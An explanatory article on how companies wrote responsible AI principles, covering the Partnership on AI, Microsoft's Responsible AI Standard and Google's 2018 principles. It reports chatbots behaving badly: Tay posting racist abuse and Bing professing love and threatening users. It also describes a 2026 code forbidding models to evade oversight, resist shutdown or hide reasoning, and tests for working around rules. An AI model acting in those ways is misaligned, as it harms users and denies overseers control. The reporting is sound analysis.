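# Responsible AI frameworks: how companies came to write them, and what their principles say

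## What responsible AI means and how companies began to write principles

Responsible AI is the practice of governing the development and use of artificial intelligence by stated principles, with staff, reviews and tools to apply them. Companies are the main users of the term. Technology firms and consultancies adopted it in the second half of the 2010s, while they were building machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) into products that sorted photographs, ranked news and screened loan applicants. Many of them now publish a list of values that their AI must respect, called a principle set, and the lists are much alike. A framework adds procedures, roles and tests to put the list into effect. Much of the debate about responsible AI concerns companies that published a list and added little else.

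Scholars define responsible AI in two ways. *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (de Laat, 2021) defines it as AI that is fair, transparent and explainable, secure and safe, protective of privacy, accountable and beneficial to mankind. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (Baker and Xiang, 2023) defines it as the practice of applying ethics to building and using AI, and notes that there is no consensus on what makes AI ethical. The difference matters in practice because a company can apply ethics diligently for years and still release a model that discriminates. Outsiders can test whether the model is fair, at least by some measure of fairness.

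The terms "trustworthy AI" and "AI ethics" overlap heavily with "responsible AI". Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, treat "responsible", "ethical" and "trustworthy" AI as interchangeable labels. The European Union prefers "trustworthy AI". An expert group that the European Commission formed in 2018 used the term for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and drew up seven requirements. De Laat matches five of them one to one with the principles that companies profess. The other two, human oversight and the well-being of society and the environment, resemble broader promises that some companies make. "AI ethics" is the broadest of the three terms because it also includes academic work on whether certain systems should exist.

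### Seven principles applied to a loan

Suppose a bank trains a model on its past loans and uses it to score new applicants by how likely they are to repay. Seven principles recur in the sets that companies and public bodies have written, and each applies to the bank in a different way.

- *Accuracy* means that the model's outputs are correct often enough for the task and the people it serves, so that applicants with good scores do mostly repay.
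- *Accountability* means that an identified person or body must answer for what the model does, and that a wrongly refused applicant can get the decision corrected.
- *Fairness* means that the model does not treat groups of people unjustifiably worse, for instance by turning down reliable borrowers more often in one ethnic group than in another.
- *Safety* means that the model does not cause harm through failure or misuse, such as approving ruinous loans after a recession has made its training data a poor guide.
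- *Security* means that the model and its data withstand deliberate attack, whether from a thief after the applicants' records or from a fraudster who has worked out which false entries raise a score.
- *Interpretability* means that people can understand why the model gave an output, so that a loan officer can tell an applicant which debts brought the score down.
- *Privacy* means limits on what the bank collects, keeps and reveals about applicants, such as a rule against buying their location history.

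Some sets of principles use "reliability" or "validity" to mean accuracy, and "explainability" or "intelligibility" to mean interpretability. Transparency is different from interpretability, although many sets combine the two. A bank is transparent if it tells applicants that a model scores them, how it built the model and what the model's limits are, but it may still be unable to explain why it refused a particular applicant.

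Accuracy is unusual among the seven. Of the 19 companies whose own principle sets de Laat compared, only the Spanish telecoms firm Telefónica mentioned it, and de Laat left accuracy out of the comparison as a normal requirement of any system. The best-known early failure of a consumer AI product was nonetheless a failure of accuracy, which engineers may well take for granted.

### From a photo label to the Partnership on AI

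In the summer of 2015, Google's new Photos app, which labelled users' pictures by their contents, filed a photograph of two Black people under "gorillas". One of them, the programmer Jacky Alciné, complained to Google. The company had apologised by 2 July, according to ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015), which also reports that the Google engineer Yonatan Zunger admitted the app had labelled people of all races as dogs. The BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* quotes Zunger as saying that the "gorillas" label was "100% not OK". The label repeated an old racist insult, but a developer who looked only at the overall error rate would have had no reason to treat it as worse than the app's other errors. In March 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of launch because users had got it to post racist abuse.

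These failures put the companies under pressure, but press accounts of the talks that led to the first joint set of principles point to other worries. The New York Times' *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, of 1 September 2016, described meetings where researchers from Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Google's parent company Alphabet discussed jobs, transport and warfare. A main concern in the industry was that regulators might write rules for AI. The five companies wanted a self-policing organisation modelled on the Global Network Initiative, in which companies and campaign groups work together on free expression and privacy.

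On the same day, a Stanford University panel published a report on AI's likely effects by 2030. The panel advised against regulating AI in general, arguing that AI has no clear definition and that its risks differ from one field to another. Peter Stone, a co-author of the report, told the newspaper that the panel did not oppose all regulation. Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who funded the Stanford project, was also one of the executives in the industry talks, so the expert case against general regulation was not wholly independent of the industry's plan to police itself.

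The first public objection came within two days. In mathbabe's *Tech industry self-regulates AI ethics in secret meetings* (2016), the mathematician and blogger Cathy O'Neil complained that outsiders could not see how these unnamed insiders thought about benefit and harm, who gets harmed, or how to measure it. Critics of company principles have made similar complaints ever since.

On 28 September 2016 the five companies announced the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society (Partnership on AI). Parloff (2016) reported in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* that each company took one of the ten board seats, with the other five left to people from universities and non-profit organisations. The new body would do research and recommend best practices on subjects including fairness, transparency, privacy and reliability, and it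 said it did not intend to lobby governments. Parloff thought the companies wanted, at least in part, to calm public fears about AI. Horvitz suggested that the research might help regulators identify the particular settings where rules made sense, according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016).

The founders also published eight tenets, several of them too vague for anyone to break. The Partnership on AI's *Tenets* commits members to seeking benefits for as many people as possible, educating and listening to the public, and supporting open research and dialogue on the ethics of AI. In the sixth tenet, which Xconomy quoted at the launch, members promise to oppose AI that would violate international conventions or human rights. That promise is more specific, so an outsider might be able to show that a member had broken it.

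Membership of the Partnership on AI grew quickly. Apple joined in January 2017, along with a first group of non-profit and academic members that included the American Civil Liberties Union, and another 22 organisations had followed by May, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2017). New members sign a declaration that they will endeavour to uphold the Partnership's tenets, so de Laat counts membership itself as a commitment to principles. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in October 2020, saying that it had seen no change in member companies' attitudes and that civil society's role was shrinking.

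The Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) confirms that the tenets are still in force. For its tenth anniversary, the organisation announced a public tracker of what its partners and others are doing and a yearly report on whether those actions produce results. Its staff wrote in *Progress Through Partnership* that, for such commitments, the field needs "evidence that they're being kept". The Partnership apparently had no regular check of that kind in its first decade.

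### The documents of 2017 and 2018

Over the next two years, new sets of principles came out every few weeks. IBM issued its first in January 2017, and the British software firm Sage followed in June. The Google-owned laboratory DeepMind and the chipmaker Intel had published theirs by October.

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade body that represents large technology firms in Washington, released its AI Policy Principles on 24 October 2017. Its president, Dean Garfield, said its members had worked on them together for a year. According to Axios' *Tech companies pledge to use artificial intelligence responsibly*, the companies promised to take steps against reasonably predictable misuse, test for harmful bias, and look for a "reasonable accountability framework" for cases in which a machine's decision replaces a person's. The last promise leaves open who would be accountable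 in the meantime, for example to a borrower who is refused a loan.

Half of the ITI document was addressed to others, including governments. Inside Privacy's *Information Technology Industry Council Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles* describes ITI's recommendations that governments fund long-term research, protect intellectual property and avoid one-size-fits-all rules. ITI also urged them to "use caution before adopting new laws, regulations, or taxes" that might impede responsible AI. Associations Now's *Tech Lobby Group's AI Principles* (2017) includes that passage and a response from Patrick Lin, who directed an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University. Lin compared self-regulation to letting the fox guard the henhouse, because nobody could punish a company that broke its commitments. The Partnership on AI had promised not to lobby, but all five of its founding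 companies belonged to ITI, a lobbying group.

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) still saw a role for legislation. In its *Comment on the Request for Information* (2018), a filing to the US government, it repeated the call for caution and asked for voluntary standards and self-attestation, under which a company vouches for its own compliance. But it also called for a national privacy law, partly because it feared a patchwork of state laws, and accepted that standards should not replace new or updated legislation.

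Consultancies were selling "Responsible AI" as a named product by the same month, and they found customers among firms that would never build their own models. On 19 October 2017, the consultancy Accenture (2017) announced that it had joined the Partnership on AI. Its technology chief, Paul Daugherty, spoke of "what we call Responsible AI", meaning "being fair, accountable, honest, transparent and human-centric" in applying AI. This is an early dated use by a consultancy but perhaps not the first, since the capitals and the "what we call" suggest that Accenture was already using the term. Accenture (2024) later said that it had also written commitments on responsible AI into its code of business ethics in 2017. Its rival PwC sold clients something similar under the title *The responsible AI framework*. PwC's undated page on the framework presents opaque AI as a reputational and financial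 risk.

In 2018 the largest developers, including Google, Microsoft, IBM, SAP and Sony, wrote or rewrote their AI principles. Google did so in June, after staff protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Schiff and colleagues counted more than 20 firms with such documents by 2019.

### Why companies wrote first

The simplest reason companies wrote principles themselves is that they had the systems. Google's engineers, unlike legislators, could see how Photos labelled people. David Kenny, who ran IBM's Watson division, told The New York Times in 2016 that government had a role but that policy often lags behind technology. No US statute dealt with AI as such, although older laws still applied. Lenders, for example, had been barred from discriminating by race since the 1970s, whether a clerk or a model made the decision.

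Fear of new laws is the best-documented motive. The 2016 account of the industry talks mentions it, and in 2017 Axios reported that ITI's members hoped to "stave off government regulation" by showing that they could police themselves. Garfield also said the industry had learned painful lessons from staying out of earlier debates, and that its members now saw that public hostility could limit what they built.

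Pressure from customers and staff also played a part, though it explains the later documents better than the first ones. Schiff and colleagues cite customer criticism, employee petitions, walkouts and resignations. The Google protests of 2018 were pressure of this kind, but they came too late to explain the partnership that five companies set up in 2016.

Critics call the effort ethics washing, meaning that companies publish principles to improve their image or ward off law without changing their conduct. The evidence on motive gives this charge considerable support. Schiff and colleagues recommend a more charitable reading, in which a company is a set of competing coalitions, so one document can express real ethical concern among some of its writers and a wish to manage reputation among others. That seems right for large firms. It also means that readers learn more from what a company did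 after publishing its principles than from its motives for publishing them.

### Whether the idea came from industry

Several other groups could also claim to have started the writing of AI principles. The most useful evidence on timing is a list of 27 sets of principles in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018). The paper puts ten under industry, four under government and thirteen under academia and non-profits. But the thirteen include the Partnership on AI, which five companies founded, and ITI, a trade body. With those two moved to industry, the list breaks down by year as follows.

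| Year | Industry | Academia and non-profits | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 2018 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 11 | 4 |

The list has two entries for 2016, both from industry. One is the Partnership's tenets, and the other is a set of ten rules that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published in the online magazine Slate that June. Companies were first on the list by some months, but non-profits and academics overtook them in 2017.

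However, the list has a gap in 2016, the year that matters most. Computer scientists had been running workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning since 2014, and members of that community wrote their own principles, Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues' *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*. Diakopoulos and Friedler (2016) presented five such principles to a general audience in *How to Hold Algorithms Accountable* on 17 November 2016. This was only seven weeks after the Partnership's launch, so the order of publication doesn't prove much about who influenced whom. The principle set's thirteen authors included one researcher at Microsoft and one at Google, so the research community and the companies overlapped in any case.

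The five principles that Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues proposed are responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness. Accuracy is a principle in its own right, and it means that developers should identify, log and explain the sources of error in a system and its data. They deliberately left out privacy because others had covered it well. They also asked for far more than the Partnership did in its tenets. A bank that followed their principles would name a person responsible for its loan model and check a random sample of its data by hand. It would publish the error rate in that sample, work out how often the model errs for different groups, and let outsiders probe the system. It would record all this in a social impact statement, revisit the statement at the design stage, before launch and after launch, and publish it when the model went into use.

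Other candidates have weaker claims to being first. The Asilomar principles, 23 guidelines from a conference held by the non-profit Future of Life Institute in January 2017, came three months after the Partnership. They cover not only products but also the values and control of highly autonomous systems, and their signatories included heads of industrial laboratories. "Responsible research and innovation", an approach that the European Commission promoted in its research funding from the early 2010s, is older than any company's principles. Schiff and colleagues list it among useful methods from outside AI. However, none of the companies' early statements cites it as a source, and the shared word "responsible" is weak evidence that they drew on it.

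The case that governments led the writing of AI principles rests on the number of documents. Baker and Xiang's survey of existing frameworks cites eight from governments and political bodies, five from industry and three from academia, and de Laat finds that declarations by outside organisations vastly outnumber those by companies. Both counts were made years after the first principles appeared, when public bodies had had time to catch up. The earliest government entry on the list by Zeng and colleagues is from a Japanese ministry in 2017.

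Being the first to publish principles is also different from being the first to have the ideas. Schiff and colleagues write that decades of research on fairness, accountability and transparency had only recently begun to reach practical settings. The US policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body for computer scientists, approved seven principles for algorithms in early 2017. ACM's American and European councils issued a joint statement that May, according to ACM SIGAI's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017). American Scientist (2017) linked the seven principles to the codes of fair information practice that privacy regulators had developed over the previous 40 years.

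The label "responsible AI" and the first widely noticed documents came from industry, but most of what the documents contain came from researchers and regulators. Researchers later adopted the label from industry, and by 2022 the computer scientists' association, ACM, was using the word "responsible". ACM (2022) asked policymakers to mandate audit trails to improve accuracy, transparency and fairness, whereas ITI had asked them for caution.

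### What 24 companies had done by 2021

de Laat went on to check what the signatories did next. The survey covers 24 companies that build AI themselves and had committed to principles by early 2021. Nineteen had statements of their own, and five, among them Amazon, Apple and Facebook, were committed only through the Partnership on AI. The searches were in English, and de Laat left out Chinese firms, as well as OpenAI because it had only recently gone commercial.

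Fourteen of the 24 companies had announced no concrete step to govern their AI. Two had made their teams more diverse. The remaining eight had set up ethics committees or review boards, but only SAP, Salesforce and DeepMind paired an internal committee with a panel of outside advisers. Google, Microsoft, IBM, Intel and Facebook relied on internal reviewers alone. Half of the 24 had produced no training material or software to help their staff apply the principles. De Laat relied on what companies published, so these counts may miss steps that companies took but did not announce.

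Google, Microsoft and IBM went well beyond the other companies, training large numbers of employees and releasing free software for measuring bias and explaining a model's outputs. IBM's fairness toolkit offered about ten methods for reducing bias. A bank could use it to reweight its records of past loans before training, to change how the model learns from them, or to adjust the model's scores afterwards. De Laat points out that the companies stood to gain from giving such tools away, because outside developers improve the code and may become paying customers. By 2021 about ten of the 24 companies had also publicly supported government regulation, mostly for high-risk uses, a clear shift from ITI's caution in 2017.

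De Laat concludes that the charge of mere ethics washing does not apply to the three leaders. The evidence is that the tools exist and the research behind them was serious. A web search could not establish whether the companies' own product teams used the tools and held back products that failed.

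## Microsoft: six principles turned into written requirements

Microsoft was one of three companies whose responsible AI work de Laat judged to be more than ethics washing. In 2022 it published the Responsible AI Standard, the rules its product teams must follow before and after releasing an AI system. Few companies have published as much detail about how they turn their values into instructions for engineers.

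### From Tay to the first Standard

Microsoft also had an early failure of its own to learn from, the chatbot Tay, which it withdrew within a day of launch in March 2016. Tay imitated an American teenager on Twitter. Users found that it would repeat whatever they told it to, and some of its own replies also turned racist and antisemitic. Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, apologised on 25 March. He explained that the company had tested Tay with varied groups of users and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had overlooked the kind that a coordinated group then used. Microsoft had been encouraged to try the idea in the United States by its chatbot XiaoIce, which already had some 40 million users in China, but XiaoIce's record turned out to be poor evidence of how a chatbot would behave on American Twitter.

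Microsoft then set up an internal committee called Aether (AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research). Microsoft's 2020 summary, *Our approach to responsible AI*, dates the committee to 2016, but a later Microsoft timeline gives 2017. Aether advises senior leaders, and its working groups have covered subjects such as bias, reliability and how to explain AI reasoning.

In January 2018 Microsoft published *The Future Computed*, a book containing six principles that the company still uses. *Responsible AI*, a Microsoft page about its internal projects, explains them roughly as follows.

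- *Fairness*: AI systems should treat all people equitably, including when they allocate opportunities, resources and information.
- *Reliability and safety*: they should work well for people in different conditions, even ones that their makers did not originally intend.
- *Privacy and security*: they should be secure and respect privacy by design.
- *Inclusiveness*: they should empower and engage everyone, including people of all abilities.
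- *Transparency*: people should correctly understand what the systems can do.
- *Accountability*: people should answer for AI systems and remain in control of them.

Microsoft's six principles do not include accuracy or interpretability, two of the seven principles that recur across the field. Both appear in the Standard, where Microsoft had to define what makes a system reliable or transparent.

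The Office of Responsible AI turned the principles into company policy. It writes the internal rules, prepares staff and customers to apply them, reviews sensitive cases and works on public policy. Microsoft issued the first version of the Standard in 2019. Around that time, O'Brien, Sweetman and two colleagues, all at Microsoft, acknowledged in *How global tech companies can champion ethical AI* that accusations of ethics washing had led to "understandable questions" about action. They described a network of "Responsible AI Champs", who advise their colleagues and pass difficult cases upwards alongside their own full-time jobs. They also reported that executives responsible for ethics at 40 companies, including Microsoft, had compared notes, and that leaders across the industry said their firms lacked even a basic framework for deciding how to design products and whom to sell them to.

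### How the Standard works

Microsoft released version 2 of the Standard in June 2022. More than 30 researchers, lawyers, designers, engineers and other specialists wrote it, according to a Microsoft reference guide. The Standard divides each principle into goals, and each goal into requirements, the steps that a team must take, according to the announcement (Microsoft, 2022). It also matches tools and recommended practices to particular requirements. A team shows that it has met a requirement by producing evidence, such as a test result or a signed-off document.

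There are 17 goals.

| Principle | Goals |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Impact assessment; oversight of significant adverse impacts; fitness for purpose; data governance; human oversight and control |
| Transparency | Intelligibility for decision making; communication to stakeholders; disclosure of AI interaction |
| Fairness | Quality of service; allocation of resources and opportunities; minimising stereotyping, demeaning and erasing outputs |
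| Reliability and safety | Reliability and safety guidance; failures and remediations; ongoing monitoring, feedback and evaluation |
| Privacy and security | Compliance with Microsoft's privacy standard; compliance with its security policy |
| Inclusiveness | Compliance with its accessibility standards |

The five accountability goals apply to every AI system. For human oversight, a team must name the people who will run and supervise the system, and design it so that they know when and how to override or interrupt it. The team must then test on a near-release version whether those people can do this in realistic conditions. The goal on fitness for purpose covers much of what other sets of principles call accuracy. A team must define the problem the system solves, list the types of error it makes and decide how much error is acceptable.

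The transparency goals are narrower. Intelligibility applies only to systems that inform decisions by or about people. A team building the bank's loan model would have to test whether loan officers and applicants could both interpret its outputs reasonably well, and whether the design discouraged officers from trusting the scores too much. The communication goal requires published documentation of a system's capabilities and limits. The disclosure goal requires teams to tell people they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, and to label realistic synthetic images, audio and video.

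Loans also fall under the second fairness goal, which covers systems that allocate resources in areas such as finance, housing and employment. The team sets a target for the largest acceptable difference in approval rates between groups. If the bank approved 60% of applicants from one ethnic group and 45% from another, the team would compare that 15-point difference with its target. Equal approval rates are one of several mathematical definitions of fairness, and these definitions can conflict. The third fairness goal would cover an error like Google's "gorillas" label. For this goal, Microsoft asks for an evaluation but no numerical target, and it concedes that methods for reducing such harms are less advanced.

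Under reliability and safety, teams set an acceptable error rate and the range of conditions in which it should hold. They also plan for unforeseen failures and record how long it would take to switch off a feature or withdraw the whole system everywhere. The Tay episode shows why a team would want to know that in advance. The Standard's last three goals are one sentence each and refer to separate company policies, so readers learn little from it about what Microsoft requires on privacy or security.

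Microsoft calls the thresholds that a system should meet before launch "Responsible Release Criteria". The Standard contains almost no numbers, and the product team normally proposes the criteria. Leaving this to the team is reasonable up to a point, because an error rate that is tolerable for film recommendations would be dangerous in a hospital. But a team under deadline pressure has a reason to propose an easy target. Missing a target also does not automatically stop a release. When a system fails its criteria for human oversight or intelligibility, the team consults its reviewers and writes a plan to manage the gap until it can close it, so a team can comply fully with the Standard and still ship a product with a known weakness.

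### A fairness goal applied to speech recognition

The first fairness goal is that AI systems should provide "a similar quality of service for identified demographic groups". When Microsoft introduced version 2, its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, illustrated the need for such rules with a study in which a Microsoft product did worse for Black speakers than for white ones.

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues published that study, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, in March 2020. They ran almost 20 hours of recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers through speech-to-text systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The Black speakers came from North Carolina, Washington DC and Rochester, New York, and the white speakers from two areas of California. The researchers matched the two sets of recordings by the speakers' age and gender.

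They then compared each machine transcript with a human one and calculated the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the human transcript

If a person says 100 words and the system gets ten wrong, leaves out five and adds four, the word error rate is 0.19. The five systems averaged 0.19 for white speakers and 0.35 for Black speakers.

| System | Black speakers | White speakers |
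|---|---|---|
| Average of all five | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Microsoft (lowest error) | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Apple (highest error) | 0.45 | 0.23 |

Microsoft's system was the most accurate for both groups, but it made 80% more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers. A company that tracked only its overall error rate or its rank among competitors would have considered the system a success. The study's main weakness is that race and region overlap in the sample, so some of the gap could come from differences between eastern and Californian speech. The researchers also compared identical short phrases spoken by Black and white speakers and found an equally large gap. They concluded that the problem was mainly in how the systems processed sound, and much less in how they handled vocabulary or grammar.

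A speech team working under the Standard would start by listing the groups that might get worse service where the product is on sale. It must consider combinations of characteristics as well as single ones. This mattered in the study, where the average error rate was 0.41 for Black men and 0.30 for Black women. Next, the team checks whether its data include enough speech from each group, and collects more where they do not. It then chooses a metric, such as word error rate, and sets a minimum level of performance for every group and a maximum difference between groups.

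Suppose the team set a maximum error rate of 0.20 for every group and a maximum gap of 0.05. The Microsoft system in the study would have exceeded both limits, with an error rate of 0.27 for Black speakers and a gap of 0.12. The team would then have to reconsider its training data and model design. Microsoft admits in this requirement that "it is seldom clear how to make such tradeoffs" between groups and overall performance, and it tells teams to consult a lawyer. If a gap remains, the team records any factor that might justify it, such as background noise, and publishes the gap for customers.

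Crampton wrote that Microsoft's testing before release had not accounted well enough for the diversity of people's speech. After the study, the company hired a sociolinguist and began collecting more varied recordings, which raised new questions about how to approach the communities concerned respectfully. The announcement gave no new error rates, so readers could not tell how much the gap had narrowed. Outside researchers, rather than Microsoft, had revealed the problem, two years after the company made fairness one of its principles.

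### Impact assessments and sensitive uses

Every AI system at Microsoft needs an impact assessment, which the team writes while it is still defining the product. Reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts. The team updates it at least once a year, and whenever the system gains a new use or moves to a new stage of release.

If Microsoft were building the loan model, the team would first explain how a score helps the bank decide whom to lend to. It would then use Microsoft's template to list everyone with a stake in the system and the possible benefits and harms to each. An applicant might get a faster answer but lose the chance to explain a gap in employment, and a loan officer might save time but come to rely on the score. Later questions in Microsoft's guide cover fairness, the maturity of the technology, the complexity of the task and setting, and the role people will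 play. At this stage, the company has no code to throw away if the exercise changes its plans. The exercise depends heavily on the imagination and candour of the team, which wants its own project to go ahead.

Some answers bring in the Office of Responsible AI. A "restricted use" is one for which Microsoft has already set special rules. A "sensitive use" goes to the Office for individual review, and the company applies three tests:

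- the system could have a consequential effect on a person's legal status or life opportunities;
- it could cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- it could restrict or undermine human rights.

The loan model would qualify under the first test. These reviews can lead the company to turn down a sale. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in April 2019 that the company had refused to supply a California police force with facial recognition for officers' cars and body cameras. He said it refused because the technology made more mistakes with women and members of minorities, so the police would wrongly stop them more often.

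Microsoft made a more public withdrawal in June 2022, with the second version of the Standard. It announced that its Azure Face service would stop inferring emotions, age, gender and other attributes from people's faces. New customers lost access at once, and existing ones had a year to stop using the features. Outside auditors had already shown that Microsoft's gender classifier did worst on darker-skinned women, but the objections to emotion inference were not limited to unequal error rates. Crampton wrote that experts did not agree on what emotions are, that inferences from faces did not carry over well between regions and groups, and that the practice raised privacy concerns.

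This applies the fitness-for-purpose goal, which requires a team to document how well a model's output represents the concept it is supposed to represent. A classifier could agree perfectly with human labellers about which faces look angry and still be bad at identifying who is angry. More training data would not solve that problem, though it might well narrow the gap in speech recognition. Microsoft kept the capability for some accessibility tools, including an app that describes the surroundings to blind people.

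### Bing, a disbanded team and an Israeli customer

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of a new Bing chatbot that ran on an OpenAI model. In the launch demonstration, the chatbot misreported figures from the clothing retailer Gap's accounts. The following week, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a long conversation in which the chatbot said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Other users posted exchanges in which it insulted or threatened them.

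Microsoft said that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it tended to mirror the user's tone. On 17 February the company limited conversations to five turns. It said it had developed the chatbot under its principles and the Standard, and that testers had tried to provoke bad outputs before release. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That is hard to accept in full, since a tester can easily ask 15 questions. The Standard requires teams to work out the conditions in which a system is reliable and test it within them. Conversation length was one of those conditions, and Microsoft did not limit it until ten days after launch. Still, it reacted faster than most companies would have, and the chatbot, unlike Tay, stayed online.

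A month later the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had eliminated its ethics and society team as part of 10,000 company-wide job cuts. The team had helped product designers apply the principles. It had about 30 members in 2020, and a reorganisation in October 2022 had already reduced it to about seven. Platformer also obtained a recording from that reorganisation in which an executive, John Montgomery, told staff that Scott and Nadella were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly.

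Microsoft replied that over the previous six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI, both in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. In May 2023 it said nearly 350 people did this work, just over a third of them full time. The Office wrote rules and reviewed cases, but former members of the team told Platformer that designers often did not know how to apply the principles to their products, and that the team's job had been to show them. Both accounts can be true, since the total could have grown even if nobody took over that job.

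The third episode concerned how a customer used Microsoft's cloud services. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft had said in May that a review had found no evidence so far that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. It hired an outside law firm to investigate the new report. On 25 September Smith told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some cloud storage and AI services.

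Smith said that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians anywhere, and that it had examined its own business records without reading the customer's data. He also thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access. Microsoft enforced its rule here, at some cost, but its commitment to customers' privacy kept it from checking whether this customer was obeying the rule. Impact assessments could not have provided that check, because they cover the AI systems that Microsoft builds, and much of the reported use was ordinary storage.

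### The new Standard and the Humanist AI Code

Version 2 is no longer in force in its original form. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a "re-engineered" Standard, written with help from more than 80 employees across over 30 teams. It sets separate duties for those who develop AI and those who deploy it, including when Microsoft deploys another company's product. Core requirements apply to all models, platforms and applications, and further requirements apply in particular scenarios, such as agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision) or chatbots that hold personal conversations. A new policy on personal conversations requires teams to prevent chatbots from behaving as if they were human and to help users avoid emotional entanglement. Roose's exchange with Bing was an extreme example of this problem.

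Microsoft reviewed more than 450 sensitive uses between July 2025 and June 2026, nearly a quarter of the 1,900 or so it has handled since 2019. More than 30% involved agents or similar forms of autonomy. It also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. These figures show that Microsoft conducts many reviews, but not how many products the reviewers stopped or changed, which would be better evidence of their influence. The report is more informative about testing. Microsoft's own researchers found that common ways of scoring safety tests, including using one AI system to judge another, can produce unreliable conclusions.

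On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. It covers the company's in-house MAI models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*) and is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

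The draft's overriding objective is that humans keep meaningful control over AI. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that models must not evade human oversight, help anyone make weapons of mass destruction or carry out offensive cyber operations. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that they must also not resist being shut down or hide their reasoning. Microsoft was not yet training models on the draft when it came out. It planned to revise the text after a public consultation and use the new version from 2027.

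In an earlier policy paper, Microsoft had already called accountability the bedrock of the six principles and taken it to mean that AI must always remain under human control. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Suleyman had said in November 2025 that the company's new superintelligence team would put control first, even at the expense of capability. By February 2026, Microsoft was using its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to assess its most advanced models for the ability to undermine human control.

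The draft code adds an explicit order of priority. The list of six principles gives engineers little help when two of them conflict. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing a task, and requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. If an agent preparing the bank's accounts lacked permission to open a file, it would have to stop and report the problem, even if it could easily get in another way. Testers can check for this by giving a model a task that it can finish only by breaking a rule.

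The code also describes how the model itself should behave, which Microsoft has to achieve through training, whereas the Standard requires employees to assess, test and document a system. Employees are still responsible for the result, but a signed form is no longer enough to show compliance. Putting control first does not settle the older conflicts, however. It does not help a speech team choose between a lower overall error rate and a smaller gap in error rates between Black and white speakers, because people would be equally in control of either system.

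## Google: limits on weapons and surveillance adopted in 2018 and removed in 2025

Microsoft's six principles describe how any AI system should behave. In June 2018 Google published principles that also named kinds of AI the company would not build. A staff protest over a military contract led to these limits. Google removed them in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

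### Project Maven and the staff protest

The US Defense Department set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google supplied software that picked out vehicles and other objects in the footage. Few Google employees knew of the contract until early 2018, when word spread inside the company and then in the press. Google said the software only flagged images for a person to review and was for "non-offensive" uses.

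About 4,000 employees signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking Google to cancel the contract and adopt a policy of never building technology for war. They argued that the military could easily use the same software to help aim weapons, whatever Google intended. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes Maven's video analysis as part of the Pentagon's targeting work. About a dozen employees resigned.

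On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Google published its AI principles six days later. The protesters got less than they had asked for, because Google planned to keep working with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

### Seven objectives and four exclusions

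Google called its principles "concrete standards" that would govern its research, products and business decisions. It set seven objectives for AI applications.

- *Social benefit*: Google would go ahead where it believed that the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks.
- *Avoiding unfair bias*: it would seek to avoid unjust effects on people, particularly effects related to characteristics such as race, gender, income or belief.
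- *Safety*: it would design cautious systems, test some of them in constrained environments and monitor them after release.
- *Accountability to people*: its systems would offer "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal", and people would control them.
- *Privacy*: it would give people the opportunity for notice and consent, and appropriate control over how it used their data.
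- *Scientific excellence*: it would work rigorously and share what it learned.
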